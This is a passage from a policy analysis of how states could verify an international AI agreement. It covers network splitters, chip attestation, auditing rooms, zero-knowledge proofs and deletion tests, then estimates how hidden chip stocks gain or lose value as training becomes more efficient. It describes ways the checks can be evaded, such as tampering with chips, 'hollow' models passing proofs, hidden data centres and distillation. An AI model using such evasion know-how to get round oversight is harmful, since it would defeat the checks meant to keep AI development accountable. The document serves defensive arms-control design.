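Neither side has to trust the other's electronics. A glass splitter gives the operator a copy of the signal sent to the inspectors, so the operator can recompute the hashes and confirm that the device sends nothing else. Both sides can examine the splitter under a microscope.

The device would make it hard to take a forbidden model out of the building, though it would not stop an operator from training one there. This is a form of containment, because the model would be kept at a site inspectors knew about, even if they did not know the model existed. Guards, shielding and filters would also have to limit leaks through unintended channels such as power lines, although leaking two terabytes of weights at one kilobit a second would take about 500 years. Network monitoring is less useful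 against forbidden research, because a new idea may be short enough to write on a page or memorise.

No one has built the complete device, though some of its parts exist. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The company that runs the Frankfurt stock exchange has used 60 commercial devices to copy and time-stamp its traffic, and researchers at Rice University have built a network switch that removes hidden messages from traffic, according to Cankaya. A treaty would probably need such a switch hard-wired into a special chip to make it harder to tamper with, and nobody has made that chip.

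Monitoring training is harder than monitoring inference. A few hundred chips can run a model for customers on their own, and the text they send out is easy to record. Chips that train a large model together exchange far more data, so inspectors would have to treat the whole cluster as one unit or tap much faster connections inside it. Amodo Design, an engineering company, is studying whether optical splitters work reliably at those speeds.

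### Attestation by the chips

Chips could also produce the evidence themselves. In a typical attestation scheme, the manufacturer puts a secret key in each chip. When the chip starts, it computes a hash of its software and signs the hash with the key. Inspectors check the signature and compare the hash with a list of approved software. The approved software could also keep a log of everything the chip runs. Some of these security features are already common in commercial chips because they protect customers from hackers.

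Baker and colleagues think that features built into chips could eventually give the smallest margin of error of any method. But a signature is only as trustworthy as the chip that produced it. An operator who has the chip for years may learn to tamper with it, and the country that designed or made it may have built in a weakness. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of verification mechanisms warns that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that states might have to replace insecure chips.

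Cankaya would abandon efforts to develop chips that two rival states can both trust. Researchers have shown that someone can sabotage a chip during manufacture without adding or moving any part of the circuit, and the change is almost impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Cankaya adds that in three decades, nuclear arms control researchers have produced mutually trusted electronics only for extremely simple tasks. This is a convincing argument against relying on attestation for an agreement in the next few years, especially since new AI hardware takes years to develop and deliver. Attestation could still serve as one check among several.

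### A jointly trusted facility

Rerunning a company's work to check it requires the company's model and its customers' data, which no state will hand to a rival. Harack and colleagues propose a jointly verified data centre in *Verification for International AI Governance*. Its computers would check data from the monitored sites without revealing either side's secrets to the other.

Cankaya would instead put a small auditing room inside each monitored data centre, possibly with only three racks of equipment, so that confidential data never leaves the building. The room would contain at least three separate computer systems, one trusted by the inspected state, one by the inspectors and one by a third party. Each would run the same check on the same data, and a result would leave the room only if they all agreed. Both sides would see every message that left. A single rigged system could block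 a result but could not forge one. If all the systems had the same flaw, however, an attacker might be able to corrupt them together.

A single joint facility would be easier to guard than an auditing room in every data centre, but operators would have to send it their most sensitive data. Cankaya prefers auditing rooms on site but leaves open which arrangement governments would consider secure enough.

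Nuclear researchers have built simpler versions, such as CIVET and TRIS, which analyse radiation from a warhead without revealing its design. CIVET shows inspectors only whether the warhead passes. An AI version would have to run large models and an ever-changing set of checks, which leaves much more room for error. The six-task study of leakage that Daley cites is a step towards an AI version, but nobody has built a complete facility and tested it against attack.

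#### Proofs without a shared room

Cryptography might eventually remove the need for a shared facility. In a zero-knowledge proof, the operator shows that a calculation is correct without revealing the data behind it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains the main steps. The operator first turns the calculation into a large set of equations and commits to the model's weights with a fingerprint, so it cannot change them later. It must then convince the inspector that it knows values that satisfy every equation. In one common method, the inspector sends a random challenge in each round, and an operator making a false claim will almost certainly answer at least one incorrectly.

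Proving a calculation takes far longer than running it. The zkLLM system needed 803 seconds on one A100 to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words). But inspectors need proofs only for a random sample. Cankaya calculates that a company with 200,000 chips could produce about 11,000 such proofs a day by setting aside 100 of them. If no proof failed that day, inspectors could be 95% confident that at most 0.028% of requests had broken the rules. Cankaya estimates that each proof would take ten times as much chip time for a model 100 times larger, though this extrapolates far beyond the models tested.

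Proofs do not solve the problem of missing records. Kimpson and colleagues also cite recent work in which a "hollow" model passed such proofs with little computation, so a valid proof may not show that the chips did as much work as the operator declared.

### How soon states could use these methods

Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not verify rules about what data centres compute if they adopted them today, but could after five years of serious effort. They deliberately assumed difficult conditions, including rapid progress in algorithms, efficient training across many small sites, and military work that an agreement would have to cover. Baker and colleagues likewise expect that states could get around technical verification methods until researchers make substantial progress.

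Cankaya wants a system that states could install within weeks or months, at less than 10% and ideally less than 1% of the cost of the monitored hardware. These are targets for a design that has not yet passed its first tests, and Cankaya asks readers of the draft to point out mistakes. Five years seems a more realistic estimate for a complete system, although states could use simple meters, chip counts and resident inspectors much earlier.

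### Sites beyond the inspectors' reach

Inspectors could also check that a state has deleted a model from a declared machine. They would fill the machine's memory with random data, then ask for pieces of that data and time the answers. A machine that had kept the model would have had to store some of the data elsewhere and would take longer to return it. According to Cankaya, the test would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of chips and hours for their disks. Amodo Design has carried out early experiments with this method. A successful test would show that the machine no longer held the model but could not rule out a copy elsewhere.

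The methods described here check only declared data centres, and Cankaya and colleagues expressly exclude undeclared computing resources from their design. Suppose inspectors think there is a 20% chance that a state has a hidden data centre. If its declared sites would pass every check whether or not the hidden one existed, a perfect result leaves the chance at 20%. Inspectors learn something about other sites only if a hidden project would leave traces at the declared ones, such as missing chips or a model copied out through the network.

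Good checks at declared sites may also lead a state to commit violations at hidden ones. If inspectors would catch 95% of violations at declared sites and 20% at hidden ones, a state that can choose will use a hidden site, and the penalty has to exceed four times the gain to deter it. The checks still make the violation harder, because the state can no longer use its lawful chips for the violation and has to acquire, house and staff a separate set.

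## How a hidden stock gains or loses value over time

A data centre that inspectors miss in the first year of an agreement may still be running in the fourth. Some of its chips will have broken by then, and other states will have had three more years to find it. But its staff may have learned to train models with far less compute, so a stock of chips that looked too small to matter when the agreement began may now be enough to matter.

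### How much more the same chips can do

AI developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less training compute, through better model designs, training methods and data. Researchers measure this progress as the factor by which the compute needed for a given level of performance falls each year. If that factor is g, then after t years N hidden chips can do the work of

N × gᵗ

chips that use today's methods. At a gain of 3 times a year, 10,000 hidden chips do the work of 270,000 after three years. At 6 times a year, they do the work of about 2.2 million. Some estimates are much higher:

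| Yearly gain | Work of 10,000 hidden chips after three years, in chips using today's methods | Time until 10,000 chips can do what 160,000 do now |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 270,000 | 30 months |
| 6 times | 2.2 million | 19 months |
| 16 times | 41 million | 12 months |
| 60 times | 2.2 billion | 8 months |

A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP currently takes 160,000 H100s about six months, and satellite searches become unreliable for sites with fewer than about 10,000 H100s. At these rates, within eight months to two and a half years, a project that satellites would probably notice today could fit into a site they might miss.

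The three-year results for gains of 16 and 60 times a year are not credible as forecasts, since even the lower one, 41 million H100-equivalents, is twice the world's present stock. Gains that fast probably last only while developers are catching up with what others have already built.

### Why the estimates differ

The estimate of about 3 times a year comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they fitted a statistical model to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the pre-training compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). That is a gain of 2.7 times a year (range 1.8 to 6.3). The estimate excludes improvements in post-training, which have since become important.

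For a newer estimate, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 38 standard tests to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as

C = k ln F + b,

where k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the methods and data. To find k, they compared models within three families of Meta's Llama models, because the members of a family share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute. They obtained an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

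The range around this estimate is 1× to 50× a year, mainly because three families are too few to determine k. Llama 2 alone gives a gain of 4× a year, and Llama 3.1 gives 20×. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it.

The highest estimates are in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which uses a simpler method. It takes several scores on a combined index of tests and, for each score, draws a line through the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The compute needed to reach a given score falls by a factor of 16 a year on the median line, and by a factor of about 60 on a weighted average of the lines. In one comparison, a model from China's Alibaba outperformed a predecessor released seven and a half months earlier that used about ten times as much compute.

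This method is very sensitive to unusual models. The lines for individual scores fall by a factor of between 2 and 30,000 a year. At one score, the line begins with xAI's Grok 3, which Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched about a week later with much less compute. That drop reflects a difference in efficiency between the two companies rather than a week of progress in training. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* acknowledges this problem and gives a final estimate of a factor of 20 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

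The estimates also measure different things. MIRI measures how quickly others can reproduce an existing capability, which they can often do cheaply by distillation (training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one). Ho and colleagues excluded models known to be distilled to isolate the effect of the final training run.

The appropriate rate of progress to assume for a hidden stock depends on what the violator wants. A violator trying to match the best pre-agreement models can use distillation and may progress at roughly MIRI's rates. But distillation can't produce a model better than its teacher, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out. A violator trying to build something unprecedented would have to rely on slower kinds of progress.

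Epoch AI guesses that the overall gain, including post-training, is about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. It calls the evidence "pretty shoddy", partly because developers often don't disclose how much compute they used. No single rate is established, so negotiators should plan for several.

### Whether a small stock gains as much

Some improvements help large training runs more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested this by training LSTMs, an older design, and transformers, the design current language models use. According to Epoch AI, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. Improvements that work equally well at every scale added little.

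Much of the measured progress may therefore have come from developers using the same few inventions at increasing scale. A hidden stock that cannot grow would not get that part of the gain. However, the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, while a hidden site with 10,000 H100s could complete a run ten million times larger in a month. Epoch AI also notes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, and attributes this mainly to better data.

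The skill of the people running the chips may matter as much as the passage of time. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analyzes 809 models and reports that shared progress cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, or about 3.5 a year. But among smaller models, some developers were up to 61 times more efficient than others. A state that assigned its best engineers to a hidden site could gain more than it would by waiting two years with a mediocre team, though their absence from their usual jobs might attract attention.

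### If research stops

Without the research ban in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, if efficiency tripled each year, the limit on how many chips may be grouped together unmonitored would have to shrink by the same factor. It would fall from 16 H100s to one in two and a half years, and ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous.

Nobody has measured how much a ban would slow progress, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave the question to future research. A hidden project could still adopt any methods that others had published before the ban. After that it would have to make its own discoveries, with a small staff and chips that it also needs for training. Small experiments are an unreliable substitute for large ones. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes improvements that help at large scale but do little, or even harm performance, at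 small scale.

Suppose that, under a ban, secret research moves at a fifth of the pace of today's open research. If open research would triple the work each chip can do every year, secret research would multiply it by 1.25. After three years, 10,000 hidden chips would do the work of 19,000, instead of 270,000 at the open pace. If open research would multiply each chip's work by 6 every year, the hidden chips would do the work of 29,000 instead of 2.2 million. If secret research moved at half the open pace, the 19,000 would become 52,000 and the 29,000 would become 147,000. Even a ban that some research evades would therefore make a large difference.

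Average rates of progress don't capture the risk of a sudden breakthrough. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed for training by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. A secret group might make a comparable discovery without other states noticing any warning signs.

AI systems could also take over the research. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, expects a large secret programme to have trouble recruiting top researchers unnoticed, because there are so few of them. That difficulty disappears if a model can do their work. Restrictions on human researchers would then achieve much less, and inspectors would have to monitor the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones.

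### Stored models

A file of model weights works as well after ten years as on the day its owner saved it, whereas some impure nerve agents lose their strength within months or years. The disk may fail, but the owner can copy the file to another. Ordinary training also produces many copies, because developers spread a model over many chips and save intermediate versions. Barnett therefore calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

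A model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on only a few, so its owner could lose nearly all of a hidden stock and still use the model.

A stored model can also improve without a new pre-training run. Developers can train it further to work through problems step by step, then let it use more compute on each answer. Epoch AI estimates that on some science and mathematics tests, early models of this kind gained about as much as they would have from ten times more training compute. Barnett points out that reaching dangerous capabilities this way might take so much compute that only large, monitored clusters could do it. If so, a small hidden stock would gain less from the method.

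How long a secret model stays valuable depends on what others release. The Chinese company DeepSeek, which publishes its weights, came close to matching OpenAI's closed model o1 within months, perhaps partly through distillation. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that Chinese developers would need about six months to catch up if the United States paused alone. So while development continues, a stolen closed model may be little better than models anyone can download for free after about six months. If an agreement stops new training and releases, the stolen model keeps its lead.

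### What time does for the inspectors

Hidden chips wear out. Meta had 419 interruptions while training Llama 3. If each had destroyed one chip, Meta would have lost about 17% of its chips a year. At that rate, about 5,700 of 10,000 hidden chips would still work after three years. Meta's real loss was probably much lower, because technicians can repair many such faults. Chips in storage would probably last longer.

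A violator could not easily replace hidden chips that broke if inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten think that stealing chips in transit becomes easier when a violator needs only a few, but that nobody could build a secret factory for advanced AI chips today. They expect that even if simpler chips became sufficient, a secret factory for them would be easier to find than the data centre it supplied.

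Chip failures alone would not offset progress in training. If training efficiency tripled each year, the 5,700 chips still working after three years would do the work of about 154,000. If a research ban reduced the gain to 1.25 times a year, failures at this rate would cancel nearly all of it.

Each month also brings another chance of discovery. Suppose that chance is a steady 5%, so 54% of hidden stocks survive a year, and that 17% of their chips fail. The average hidden stock, counting those discovered as zero, then gains value only if training efficiency improves by more than

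1 / (0.54 × 0.83) ≈ 2.2 times a year.

Most estimates of the gain from open research are above this threshold, and a ban that worked reasonably well would bring the gain below it. On these assumptions, hidden stocks gain value on average while research continues, which helps the hider, and lose value once it stops, which helps the inspectors. The average can mislead because a single surviving stock might be enough for a breakout, and the survivors are likely to be the best hidden.

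Lawful systems may also outgrow a hidden stock. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that better hardware and higher spending have increased the compute used in the largest training runs about fourfold a year, on top of gains in efficiency. A stock of fixed size gets only the efficiency gains, so its compute relative to the largest runs would shrink by a factor of about 64 in three years. On the capability scale that Ho and colleagues use, the best models improve by 0.55 units a year, while those of a developer with constant compute would improve by about 0.3. After three years, the difference would be about 70% of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of the leading models' performance to compute.

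A hidden stock would stop falling behind if an agreement strictly limited lawful training. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, for example, would never allow training above 10²⁴ FLOP. A looser agreement would leave the violator further behind, but it would also allow more powerful lawful models.

### What an agreement would have to revise

The limit on training compute needs revising most urgently. To keep the strongest model that anyone can train under the limit equally capable, negotiators would have to lower the limit as fast as efficiency rises. Keeping it within a factor of two of the right level would mean revising it about every eight months if efficiency grows 3 times a year, every five months at 6 times, and every two to three months at MIRI's rates. Governments are unlikely to negotiate that often.

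They could instead set the limit at a tenth of the level they think necessary and review it every year. This margin would cover a gain of up to tenfold per year, which is Epoch AI's best guess. A breakthrough as large as the transformer would use up most of the margin at once, so the agreement would also need to allow early reviews.

The draft by Scher and colleagues lets the parties change its limits. But if every reduction needed consensus, either the United States or China could block it. An automatic yearly reduction that took consensus to suspend would be safer, because the limits would keep tightening during a deadlock. The reductions could not continue forever. If the ceiling were divided by three each year, it would fall from 10²⁴ FLOP to 10²² in a little over four years, and the draft currently lets anyone train below 10²² FLOP without permission.

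Each review would also have to cover the number of chips that may go unmonitored, the list of approved training methods, and which existing models are now capable enough that inspectors should monitor their use. Inspectors should also update their estimate of the hidden stock by subtracting likely failures and adding any new chips that have gone missing.

Measuring efficiency would become harder under a research ban. Current estimates depend on developers releasing new models and on outsiders knowing roughly how much compute they used, and a ban would leave few new models to compare. Inspectors could authorise a small team to test how little compute it needs to reproduce an older model's performance with known methods. They could use the results to decide how far to lower the limit, but the results would also help anyone with hidden chips, so the team would need to work under tight security.
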